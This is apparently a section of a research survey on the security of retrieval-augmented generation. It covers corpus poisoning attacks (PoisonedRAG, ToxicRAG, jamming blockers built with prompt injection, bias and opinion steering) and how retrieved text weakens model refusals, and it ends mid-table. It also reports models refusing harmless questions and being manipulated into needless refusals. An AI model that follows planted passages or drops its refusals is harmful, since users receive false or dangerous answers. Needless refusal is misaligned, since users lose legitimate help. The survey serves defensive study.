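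Even among encoders that use cosine similarity, E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif link this to anisotropy, meaning that even unrelated texts have similar vectors, which is true of E5 but not MiniLM. If all question vectors lie in a narrow cone, one passage can be close to more of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because real passages in a narrow cone also score higher, and the attacker's passage has to outscore them. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of encoders that also differ in other ways.

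Two newer encoders built on language models were also vulnerable. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was about as vulnerable to attacks on a subject as the average of the nine encoders, and Stella, with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly less so. When the attack targeted a single known question, GASLITE's passages ranked in the top ten results every time with both.

### Gibberish and plain sentences

Optimised gibberish and fluent false claims suit different attackers. Gibberish can be retrieved for many questions whose wording the attacker doesn't know, but producing it takes hours of computation and access to the encoder or its embeddings, and it contains no claim for the generator to repeat. A copied question followed by a false claim takes almost no work to write and reads like an FAQ entry, but the attacker has to guess what people will ask.

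Attackers can also keep a readable message fixed and optimise only the words around it. Zhong and colleagues tried this with a conspiracy theory about the government. With Contriever, one such passage reached the top 20 for 12 per cent of questions, and a set of ten did so for 60 per cent. The figures for gibberish passages had been 84 per cent for one and 98 per cent for ten, so including the message made retrieval much less frequent.

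The subject of the message also affects retrieval. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried the simple method too, filling the space after an unrelated toxic statement with the target question. Depending on the encoder, these passages reached the top ten for 31 to 96 per cent of the questions. PoisonedRAG's passages did better, partly because the false claim was itself about the question. It is therefore easier for an attacker to change the answer to a question than to show people an unrelated message.

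Gibberish is also easy to notice, and a filter for unnatural text can remove it. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a fluency term to GASLITE's objective, the attack kept most of its success against E5 after such filtering.

### Attacks with a single passage

Five passages about the same question might attract attention on a site that shows who posted what, so later work limits the attacker to one. The generator then usually receives the planted passage together with several real ones that contradict it, and the planted passage has to give a reason to reject the right answer. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), calls the right answer outdated and presents the false one as current. It has two versions, one with a fixed template and one that a language model rewrites to sound more natural. Another attack, AuthChain, builds a chain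 of evidence and cites an authority.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this into a short story. Despite the name, it tests for false answers, not toxic language. The story first states the accepted answer, then invents events that overturned it and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In one example, the story claims that newly found studio contracts show a film's cast list was wrong. A language model checks whether the story alone leads it to the false answer, and revises the story up to twice if it doesn't.

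Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on four small generators, planting one passage per question and retrieving five. In the table, success is the percentage of questions that received the false answer, given as a range across the four generators. The last column shows the percentage of questions with any planted passage in the top five.

| Attack | Success, Natural Questions | Success, MS MARCO | Planted passage in the top five, MS MARCO |
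|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46 | 34–43 | 88 |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58 | 28–45 | 83 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77 | 58–62 | 83 |
| AuthChain | 80–83 | 53–61 | 77 |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91 | 61–63 | 66 |

PoisonedRAG succeeded far less often with a single passage than with five, where its success rate was 97 per cent. The two tests also used different generators and retrievers, but the drop suggests that much of the original success came from crowding out the real passages.

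The MS MARCO columns show a trade-off between the two conditions. PoisonedRAG's copied questions got passages into the top five most often but changed fewer than half of those answers. ToxicRAG's stories got there least often but nearly always changed the answer when they did. They changed the answers to 61 to 63 per cent of questions, close to the maximum of 66 per cent, which is the share of questions with a planted passage in their results.

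The figures for Natural Questions are weak evidence about real systems, because Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 of its 2.7 million passages, those that belonged to the chosen questions, and then added 100 planted ones. Nearly half of the collection was false, as were 47 per cent of the passages the search returned with ToxicRAG. For MS MARCO they indexed about 9,100 real passages, still a tiny part of the original 8.8 million. In a separate test with up to 100,000 HotpotQA passages, ToxicRAG's success varied less with the size of the collection than CorruptRAG's did.

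ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain is also uncertain. Each figure comes from one run with 100 questions, and the attacks may not have faced the same questions. With Llama-3-8B as the generator, the main test on Natural Questions gave 88 per cent, but a later test with what appear to be the same settings gave 71. That gap is more than three times ToxicRAG's 5-point lead over AuthChain with this generator. The larger difference between the plain and the more elaborate texts is more believable because it appears on all three datasets, and a passage surrounded by contradicting evidence would plausibly do better if it accounted for the contradiction.

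### Passages that stop a system from answering

An attacker may only need to stop the system from answering, which Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*. For instance, a business might want to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary. Jamming is harder for users to notice than a false answer, because a reply such as "I don't know" contains no claim to check against other sources, and language models often give it for legitimate reasons.

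The attacker adds one "blocker" document, and the system retrieves it together with four real passages that may well contain the answer. Like PoisonedRAG, the design copies the question to meet the retrieval condition. This brought the blocker into the results for more than 97 per cent of target questions and never for unrelated ones. To meet the generation condition, the researchers aimed for replies that claim a lack of information, a safety risk or a danger of misleading the user. They compared three kinds of text:

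- an explicit instruction to ignore the other passages, which is a prompt injection
- a passage by GPT-4 that should lead to the refusal, usually without giving orders
- a sequence of 50 tokens that the researchers optimised by trial and error

For the optimised version, the researchers changed the passage one token at a time, asked the system the question again, and kept the change that brought its reply closest to the desired refusal. They didn't need any knowledge of the encoder or the generator. In many settings the optimised passage worked better than the explicit instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would not be enough.

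Making one blocker can take some 32,000 questions, because the method tests 32 candidates in each of up to 1,000 rounds. For each question, the attacker has to edit the document and wait for the system to index the new version. Most operators of public services would notice or block this. The attacker could instead develop the blocker on a private copy of a similar system, and Shafran and colleagues tested whether blockers transfer to larger commercial models.

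They also found that models with higher scores on existing safety tests were more vulnerable to jamming, presumably because a model that readily refuses doubtful requests is also easier to manipulate into refusing harmless ones. A safety score therefore doesn't measure how reliably a system answers when someone is trying to stop it from answering.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments make the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice. They usually retrieve five passages, while OpenAI's file-search tool adds up to 20 chunks by default. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded less often as the number of retrieved passages rose above the number planted, because the extra passages were real ones. An attacker could plant more passages, and might make them support one another, but the attack would then be easier to notice.

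PoisonedRAG, ToxicRAG and the jamming attack also assume that the attacker knows the question. Shafran and colleagues defend this assumption for systems that fill in standard questionnaires, where the wording is fixed. Elsewhere the attacker has to guess the question, but a good guess may be enough. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, PoisonedRAG's success dropped from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions and from 91 to 79 per cent on MS MARCO. It fell further, to between 52 and 72 per cent, when a search agent looked for the answers, probably in part because the agent writes its own queries.

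The researchers mostly indexed each crafted passage whole and gave the generator the encoder's top results without a reranker. A copied question and a 30-word claim fit easily into one chunk if the attacker publishes them as a short page. Inside a longer article, other text would dilute them, as in the padded documents that Dinzinger and colleagues tested. Tests of whole pipelines can show whether a crafted passage still reaches the generator after both chunking and reranking.

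The generators were weak by current standards. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and the models in the ToxicRAG tests had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Newer models may be better at detecting that one passage contradicts the rest. Size alone did not help in PoisonedRAG, where GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 88 per cent for the much smaller Vicuna-7B.

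The tests may understate the risk for private information, because they mostly used public questions on topics partly covered by the generator's training data. If the question were about a company's leave policy, only the handbook would contradict a false passage.

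## Whether retrieved text weakens a model's refusals

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Harmful compliance is when a model answers such a request anyway. Much of the training uses conversations without documents, so a model that refuses a request when it appears alone may answer it when the prompt also contains several passages on the subject. In the experiments below, the user openly asks for something harmful, and the documents are genuine rather than planted.

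### Refusals with and without retrieval

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. They chose the paragraphs with BM25, the keyword method, so their results show the effect of added text, not of embeddings. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2 per cent with them. Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given the paragraphs.

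The researchers then checked whether unsafe paragraphs could explain the unsafe answers. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if two language models agreed that at least one paragraph in it was unsafe. Only 5.3 per cent of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

| Model | No passages | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
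|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Because unsafe sets of passages were rare, 82 per cent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe sets. The last column probably overstates the effect of unsafe passages, because most of them were retrieved for questions about malware, one of the subjects on which Llama-3-8B was least safe even without passages. The middle column may also be too high. A passage counted as unsafe only if both judges agreed, so some passages that helped with a harmful request may have been counted as safe. However, An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found the method effective.

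Two models, Zephyr and Gemma-7B, became slightly safer when given safe passages, but neither result is reassuring. Zephyr had little safety training to weaken. Gemma-7B was bad at using documents and refused 22 per cent of harmless questions even though the passages contained the answers.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that decide whether to search. The agents used four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each tested with three search tools, one for Wikipedia and two for the web. On two sets of harmful requests, XSTest and SafeArena, refusals fell in all 30 combinations of model, search tool and request set. GPT-4o-mini refused 96 per cent of the XSTest requests on its own and 85 to 89 per cent as an agent. On SafeArena, its refusal rate fell from 75 per cent to between 57 and 68 per cent.

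In one test that used embeddings, Llama-3.2-3B searched Wikipedia with ColBERTv2, and its refusal rate fell from 97 to 68 per cent on XSTest and from 82 to 36 per cent on SafeArena. With the other Wikipedia tool, the same model still refused 86 per cent of requests on XSTest and 65 per cent on SafeArena. The two agents also ran on different software with different prompts, so the larger drop doesn't show that embedding search is more dangerous.

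A model that doesn't refuse a request may still give a harmless answer. In the ColBERTv2 test, the average safety score on XSTest fell only from 4.83 to 4.59 out of 5, so many of the additional answers were probably harmless. The drop on SafeArena, from 4.65 to 3.54, is much more worrying.

In the main tests with harmful requests, "uncensored" models, whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed, always refused less often than agents with retrieval, though sometimes only by a point or two. The claim in the paper's abstract, that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than uncensored models without it, is therefore too strong for harmful requests. It fits the ColBERTv2 test and some questions about social bias better.

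### Passages with the answer, without it, or on another subject

A fixed-context test can show whether the content of the passages matters or whether any added text would have the same effect, which a comparison of retrieval with no retrieval can't. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia articles. It tested five open models on 346 of these questions under four conditions: no passages, passages including one with the answer, passages on the same subject without the answer, and random harmless passages. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the correct answer, which doesn't measure how harmful the replies were.

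| Model | No passages | Passage with the answer | Same subject, no answer | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three classifiers checked each reply separately for harm, and a reply counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The rates of unsafe replies were lower than the accuracy rates, partly because the classifiers often labeled accurate descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes as safe. All five models gave unsafe replies most often when a passage contained the answer and least often when the passages were random. When the passages were on the same subject but lacked the answer, the rate of unsafe replies was about the same as without passages or lower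 for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, slightly higher for Phi-4, which started from a low level, and clearly higher for Qwen.

Qwen's accuracy hardly changed in that condition, so most of its additional unsafe replies probably didn't match the reference answer. In one example, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the requested information, then gave its own general directions. With random passages, it wrote only that the information was missing.

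Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, ran a similar experiment with 1,405 web pages and 320 harmful requests. They graded each page's stance, from opposing the request, as safety warnings and fact-checks do, to providing exactly what it asks for. Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters fetched the pages with a tool. GPT-4o then scored their answers from 1 for a full refusal to 5 for full compliance.

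| Page the model fetched | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| On another subject | 1.72 |
| On the subject, opposing the request | 2.25 |
| On the subject, neutral | 2.71 |
| On the subject, providing what was asked for | 2.91 |

Even pages that warned against an act made models more willing to help with it, which Nawal and colleagues call the Safe Source Paradox. For instance, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat but wrote one after fetching a page on how building staff should respond to such threats.

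The paper describes the increase from 1.80 to 2.25 as 25 per cent. This is a percentage of the original score, and it would be different if the scale started at 0 instead of 1. It does not mean that the share of harmful answers rose by 25 percentage points. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. Its size is uncertain, because the midpoints of the paper's confidence intervals average about 0.26 points, while the reported increase is 0.45 points.

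The two experiments have three models in common, and their results for those models are closer than the overall results suggest. Warning pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.93, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose by only 0.17 and Gemma-3-12B's fell by 0.05. Qwen was also the exception in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where passages that lacked the answer did not harm the other two. Nawal and colleagues tested eight models, four of them from the Qwen2.5 family. Scores rose by an average of 0.70 for those four and 0.20 for the other four, so the Qwen2.5 models account for much of the average increase across all eight.

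Six commercial models, none of them a current leading model, showed the same effect, mostly on a smaller scale. Warning pages raised the score by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, but by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These averages leave out requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. For those requests, pages about copyright enforcement lowered the scores of four of the six models by 1.75 to 3.38 points. Nawal and colleagues excluded these requests because the pages discuss enforcement and not the requested work. That is reasonable, but including them would make the average change clearly negative for three of the six models.

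### Whether irrelevant text really leaves refusals intact

Random passages gave the safest results, but in many *RAG-Safety-Bench* replies the model declined because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was harmful. Without passages, Phi-4 refused to discuss a method of causing fatal car accidents and called the request inappropriate. With passages about gardening, it replied that they didn't mention the subject. Both replies are safe, but the second depends on the model treating the documents as its only source. If the prompt let it use its own knowledge, irrelevant passages might not prevent a harmful answer.

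Nawal and colleagues had six models fetch a Wikipedia article about bicycles and then respond to a harmful request that didn't mention the article, so the models were free to ignore it. They scored about 1.74 on average, compared with about 1.80 when they had fetched nothing. The irrelevant text therefore left refusals about as strong as before.

### Explanations for the weaker refusals

The simplest explanation is that retrieved text supplies information the model didn't have. This accounts for the large increases in *RAG-Safety-Bench* when a passage held the answer. A passage can also help a model give a harmful answer without being dangerous itself. An and colleagues describe a model that turned a document about police use of GPS trackers into advice on escaping pursuit.

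A lack of information can't explain why warning pages make models more compliant, though. Nawal and colleagues looked at cases where such a page had made one of two Qwen models more compliant. GPT-4o scored the pages at about 2 on the five-point scale and the models' answers at more than 4. Most of the harmful detail must have come from the models, which had refused to provide it before.

An and colleagues suggest instead that a model given relevant documents may treat the topic as acceptable and then draw on its own knowledge to be helpful. Nawal and colleagues tested this idea on 50 requests for each of the two Qwen models, chosen because a warning page had weakened the model's refusal. They measured the probability that the model's first word would begin a refusal.

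| Text the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| The warning page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The warning page with its dangerous terms replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| A page on another subject | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Replacing the dangerous terms brought back most of the refusals, even though the page kept its warnings and sentence structure. The terms must therefore have caused much of the drop in refusals. This is good evidence about the mechanism in these two models, but other models may work differently, and we can't estimate how common the effect is from selected requests.

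Yu and colleagues instead favour the explanation that retrieval changes the task. A model told to search, read and summarise may prioritise completing those steps over judging whether it should. Some of Nawal and colleagues' results fit this. Models that fetched a page scored 2.66 on average, compared with 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same text into the prompt. When the model fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction and received the harmful request only afterwards, the score was 2.44. Nawal and colleagues argue that a model that has already acted on a harmful request is less likely to refuse it.

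Fetching has a smaller and less consistent effect than relevance. Only five of the eight models scored higher with a fetched page than with pasted text. For DeepSeek-V3, separating the fetch from the request made compliance worse.

The way a tool is described can weaken a model's refusals even before the model uses the tool. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 58 per cent of harmful requests as a chatbot, but only 3 per cent of the same requests as an agent with tools. The researchers traced the drop mainly to the structured code format in which developers describe tools to a model. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored most of the model's internal ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

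This result is about tool formats, not retrieved text, but it may explain part of the drop that Yu and colleagues found, since their agents differed from the plain models in their instructions and tools as well as in what they read. It can't explain all of it, because the models that fetched off-topic pages for Nawal and colleagues also had a tool and instructions for using it, and their scores stayed near the level without retrieval. The difference may come from the requests, because Pan and colleagues asked for actions that the tools could carry out.

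Yu and colleagues go further and conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the system retrieves. They found most of the drop with a single document, and only a little more with ten documents per search and four rounds of searching. A better search method nearly tripled the share of relevant documents found and made little difference to safety, but they measured that improvement on a fact-checking dataset, not on the harmful requests. All of their agents also tried to find relevant text, so the tests with random and off-topic pages are a more direct check of whether content matters. In those tests, it mattered a great deal.

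Longer prompts alone could also weaken refusals, since safety training tends to use short ones, but at the lengths tested this is the weakest of the explanations. An and colleagues found that models gave more unsafe answers as the number of passages grew, but the added passages were also relevant to the subject. Random passages, which also lengthen the prompt, had the opposite effect. Pan and colleagues lengthened a chatbot's prompt with harmless text until it matched the agent's. Llama's internal refusal signal was stronger for a harmful request than for a harmless one 93 per cent of the time with the short prompt, 92 per cent with the long one and 74 per cent with tool descriptions.

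The best-supported explanation for weakened refusals is that retrieved text supplies information, which raised harmful compliance in every model in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The topic of the text also has a licensing effect in some models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, but this effect is small or absent in others. Task framing appears to add to both effects.

### Why the results differ

An and colleagues found that safe passages made most models less safe, while *RAG-Safety-Bench* found this clearly in only one of five models. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the passages. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the article that contained the answer. An and colleagues used the passages BM25 ranked highest and labelled them afterwards, so a "safe" passage could still contain something useful.

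The requests differed too. An and colleagues included requests for political campaign material, misinformation and personal legal or financial advice. Almost any relevant text helps with these, because the model can work it into a speech or a recommendation. In one of their examples, the model used a document on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out specialist advice and requests to write harmful content. Its requests are for facts, so a passage that lacks the requested fact is of little use.

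This would also help explain why warning pages had a stronger effect in the study by Nawal and colleagues. Both cases they describe in detail are writing tasks. A fact-check that debunks a claim of genocide contains the names, places and accusations a model needs to write a false encyclopedia entry.

The choice of judge also affects the numbers. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the three classifiers flagged 14, 17 and 20 per cent of the same answers as unsafe, and they disagreed much more on some subjects. For fraud and scams, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2 per cent of the answers and WildGuard flagged 16 per cent. An and colleagues used a single classifier, while Nawal and colleagues used a five-point score that also counts partial compliance. A model that starts adding a few general details to its refusals could look unchanged on the first measure and worse on the second.

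The studies also used different prompts. Nawal and colleagues gave every model a standard instruction to avoid harmful content, which should have strengthened refusals both with and without retrieved pages. An and colleagues told models to answer only from the documents, but the results barely changed when the models could also use their own knowledge.

Retrieved text weakens refusals less in larger models, but it still weakens them. Yu and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma on SafeArena. When the models had a Wikipedia tool, refusals fell from 82 to 24 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 91 to 70 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter one. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that a well-trained model can refuse almost as often with retrieved text as without it. All the models in these studies are small or old by current standards, so the experiments don't show how the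 leading models of late 2026 behave.

### What distorted retrieval does to refusals

Embedding distortion often replaces relevant passages with less relevant ones. On this evidence, that doesn't make models less likely to refuse. If someone asks for help with a crime and the retriever returns passages about gardening, the model is about as likely to refuse as it would be with no passages. It may also reply that the documents don't help.

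A distractor, by contrast, stays on the subject. It resembles the on-topic passages in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which made Qwen clearly less safe, and the warning pages that Nawal and colleagues used. A retrieval error can therefore weaken a refusal in some models if the wrong passage still discusses the dangerous subject. This will seldom happen with a company assistant that searches a staff handbook. It is more likely in collections on medicine, chemistry or computer security, where ordinary documents contain many terms related to dangerous subjects.

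An attacker could plant crafted passages that contain harmful instructions. The generator would then receive a passage with the answer, the condition in which models complied most often. But the person asking would still have to want the harmful answer, and someone who can plant the instructions usually has easier ways to share them.

Distortion can also hinder an attacker. An and colleagues tested two methods that add optimised text to the end of a harmful question to make a model comply. Endings that worked on Llama-3-8B without retrieval mostly failed when the model also received retrieved passages. The researchers then optimised new endings with those passages in the prompt. These worked well as long as the passages stayed the same, but adding an ending to the question changed which passages the search returned, and success fell again.

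None of these studies changed the embeddings while keeping the request, prompt and generator the same. An and colleagues used keyword search, two other teams chose the text themselves, and Yu and colleagues changed the whole agent. The conclusion about distortion is therefore an inference from how models respond to different kinds of text. An experiment could test it directly by moving a harmful request's embedding step by step and recording which passages were retrieved and whether the model refused.

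### When the retriever works as intended

An accurate retriever can also serve harmful requests, because its training rewards a good match whatever the question is about. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) studies this misuse in retrievers that accept instructions about what to look for. Someone who can see the search results can read the harmful passage there even if the generator refuses to answer.

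Such text isn't hard to find on the open web. Nawal and colleagues had a language model write and revise searches for each of their 320 requests, using ordinary search engines. For 296 of the requests, they found a page that GPT-4 rated as providing exactly what the request asked for, though some of these requests were only for copyrighted text.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Qwen answered 83 per cent of the harmful questions correctly when a passage contained the answer and 2 per cent when the passages were random. With a retriever that found the right passage half the time and returned random text otherwise, it would give correct answers to roughly 43 per cent. Repairing a distorted retriever would therefore also make this system more useful to someone with harmful aims, unless the developer adds a check elsewhere.

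Checking the documents is not enough. Nawal and colleagues ran the classifier Llama Guard 3 on the pages alone, and it flagged only 39 per cent of those that provided what a request asked for and 19 per cent of those that opposed it. Removing every warning page would be a poor policy anyway, since nearly everyone else finds them useful. Replacing each page with a 400-word summary helped somewhat, reducing the increase in the harm score from 0.92 to 0.58. Giving the model only the five most relevant chunks reduced the increase only to 0.88, because the selection kept the text closest to the request.

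A filter on the finished answers worked better. When a page was fetched, it cut the share of harmful answers from 46 to 5 per cent, close to the 4 per cent that remained without retrieval. However, its false-positive rate was 21 to 25 per cent with fetched pages, compared with 7 to 9 per cent without them.

Instructions to consider safety before searching and answering had mixed results in tests by Yu and colleagues. With one of the web tools, they raised Llama's refusals on SafeArena from 61 per cent to 82, its level without retrieval. But with the Wikipedia tool, GPT-4o-mini's refusals on XSTest fell from 85 to 76 per cent.

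Llama Guard 3 flagged 97 per cent of the harmful requests when it was given only the request, and 86 per cent when it was also given the page. It flagged none of 488 harmless requests in either case. A developer can therefore catch most openly harmful requests before any search takes place. The check fails when the request looks innocent. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with an instruction to summarise the same pages, Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the requests on their own, and only 35 per cent when it was also given the page.

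## Whether retrieved text makes answers more toxic, biased or one-sided

Most people who use a RAG system ask harmless questions that the model has no reason to refuse, but retrieved text can still make the answers more offensive, prejudiced or one-sided. This happens only if the search returns slanted text and the generator reflects it in the answer. Researchers have done much less work on whether such answers change what readers think.

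### Toxic prompts and toxic evidence

In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), Wang, Ping and colleagues measured how retrieval affects the toxicity of text written by RETRO, a model that learned to use retrieved text during its original training. RETRO only continues the text it receives and is not a chat model. As it writes, it repeatedly uses its most recent text to search for similar chunks, which influence what it writes next.

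The researchers compared RETRO with a GPT model of the same size that had no retrieval. Both models continued the prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, some of which are offensive. The table gives the estimated probability of toxic output, in per cent. The ranges cover three settings of a filter described below.

| Model and database | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
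| GPT, no retrieval | 37 | 74 | 27 |
| RETRO, its own training text | 39–40 | 76–77 | 29–30 |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 35 | 71–73 | 25–26 |

RETRO and the model without retrieval were trained on the same text, so retrieval only gave RETRO parts of its training data again. RETRO wrote more toxic text than the model without retrieval, but its output, with a mean toxicity of 0.146, was less toxic than the retrieved evidence, which had a mean of 0.177. Evidence from Wikipedia had a mean toxicity of 0.132.

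Wang and colleagues suggest that toxic prompts retrieve toxic evidence, which makes the output worse. This could happen because an embedding reflects a text's tone as well as its subject. In a two-number embedding, for example, the first number might represent subject and the second hostility. A hostile question at (0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a neutral passage at (1, 0) and 1 with an equally hostile passage. If the user asked the same question politely, at (1, 0), the neutral passage would rank first. RETRO could make the problem worse as it writes because its toxic output becomes part of the next search, whereas a simple RAG system searches only once, before it answers.

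The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers report that toxicity rose more for toxic prompts, but only the worst-output score did, by 0.02 for toxic prompts and 0.01 for the others. In the table, toxicity rose by 2 to 3 points for both groups. The 0.177 figure is a single average, so it doesn't show that toxic prompts retrieved more toxic passages than other prompts did.

Filtering the retrieved text made little difference. The researchers had RETRO fetch up to ten neighbours and keep the two least toxic. But the more distant neighbours were less similar to the prompt, and the researchers suspect the model made little use of them. Using a cleaner database worked only slightly better, with a drop from 37 to 35 per cent.

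Published tests of this kind on current chat models seem rare. Developers train those models to avoid offensive language, so the RETRO figures are a poor guide to how current models would answer a hostile question.

### Stereotypes in the collection

There is more evidence on social bias. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, used BBQ, a benchmark whose questions tempt a model to rely on stereotypes. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". For ambiguous questions like this, the researchers calculated

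Diff-Bias = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers

If a model answers "unknown" to 75 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in 18 and goes against it in 7, it scores 11. A score of 0 can mean that the model made no errors or that its errors cancelled out.

The document collection held 64,142 single sentences from nine datasets of stereotypes. The sentences came in pairs, such as a claim that women can't drive and the same claim about men, so the researchers could index only the stereotypes, only their opposites, or both. For each question, the system retrieved ten sentences using an OpenAI embedding model. The table gives Diff-Bias on ambiguous questions about gender for six of the 16 generators. The Llama and Qwen models are the versions trained to follow instructions.

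| Generator | No retrieval | Stereotypes only | Both | Opposites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.4 | 4.6 | −3.1 | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Retrieving stereotypes raised the scores of all 16 generators, and for ten of them the confidence intervals with and without retrieval didn't overlap. The paper claims that retrieving the opposite sentences lowered every score, but three rose slightly, including o4-mini's.

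Qwen2.5-72B was almost unbiased without retrieval, but its bias score rose by nearly 13 points when the retrieved text contained stereotypes, compared with 7 points for Qwen2.5-14B. These results support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that choosing a larger or better-aligned model is not a sufficient defence. A low score without retrieval only shows how a model behaves when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a stereotype.

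Extra training against gender bias helped less than the researchers suggest. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's bias score from 10.0 to 6.3 without retrieval, but only from 24.0 to 21.7 when the model retrieved stereotypes, so the increase caused by retrieval grew from 14.0 to 15.4. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the increase shrank. Bias also fell in all four models tested when GPT-3.5 first condensed the retrieved sentences into a neutral summary for the generator. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, for example, the score fell from 14.5 to 6.4.

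The share of stereotypes among the retrieved sentences did not predict how biased the answers were. When the researchers indexed both kinds of sentence, 46 per cent of those BM25 retrieved were stereotypes, and GPT-3.5's bias score was 17.4. With the Contriever encoder, 59 per cent were stereotypes, but the score was 9.8. One possible reason is that a single stereotype about secretaries may influence the answer about the board meeting more than several about driving.

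The effect was much smaller when the question's own text contained the answer. It also appeared in Chinese, where the average score rose from 9.0 to 31.8 with questions about gender and machine-translated stereotypes.

These experiments show how easily stereotypes can influence a generator, but not how often that happens in practice. Few real collections consist of bare stereotypes, and a user's question would usually retrieve longer documents that also contain other information.

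### Planted documents that increase bias

An attacker could write documents that present stereotypes as research findings. In *Bias Amplification in RAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) optimised documents to appear credible, cite invented studies and lead a model to the stereotyped answer. On positively worded BBQ questions about gender, such as who is good at maths, the attack raised the share of stereotyped answers from 33 to 80 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13 to 80 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

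The attack, called BRRA, requires more than adding text, because it also moves the documents' stored vectors towards the question's vector and places the documents first in the index. The altered vectors may have been unnecessary, since BM25, which doesn't use vectors, also retrieved planted documents for every question in one of the tests.

The tests probably had only about 15 questions each, since most of the BBQ scores are multiples of one fifteenth. A single answer would then change a score by about 7 points. An increase from 33 to 80 per cent is still large. But Wang and colleagues also claim that BRRA works better than prompt injection, which produced the stereotyped answer for 75 per cent of the same kind of question, and a 5-point difference is too small to support that claim.

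### Steering answers to contested questions

Some questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, have no agreed answer, but an attacker can still influence the system's answer by making documents on one side easier to find. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 30 controversial questions in a collection of about 500,000 documents. They took three to ten documents that already argued for the desired side and added a few words optimised for retrieval. The system retrieved three documents per question.

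A language model then rated each answer as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2). The table shows the results with Llama-3-8B as the generator, with ranges covering attacks in both directions.

| Encoder | Increase in the desired side's share of the top three, in points | Answers counted as successfully changed, per cent | Average shift in the answer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
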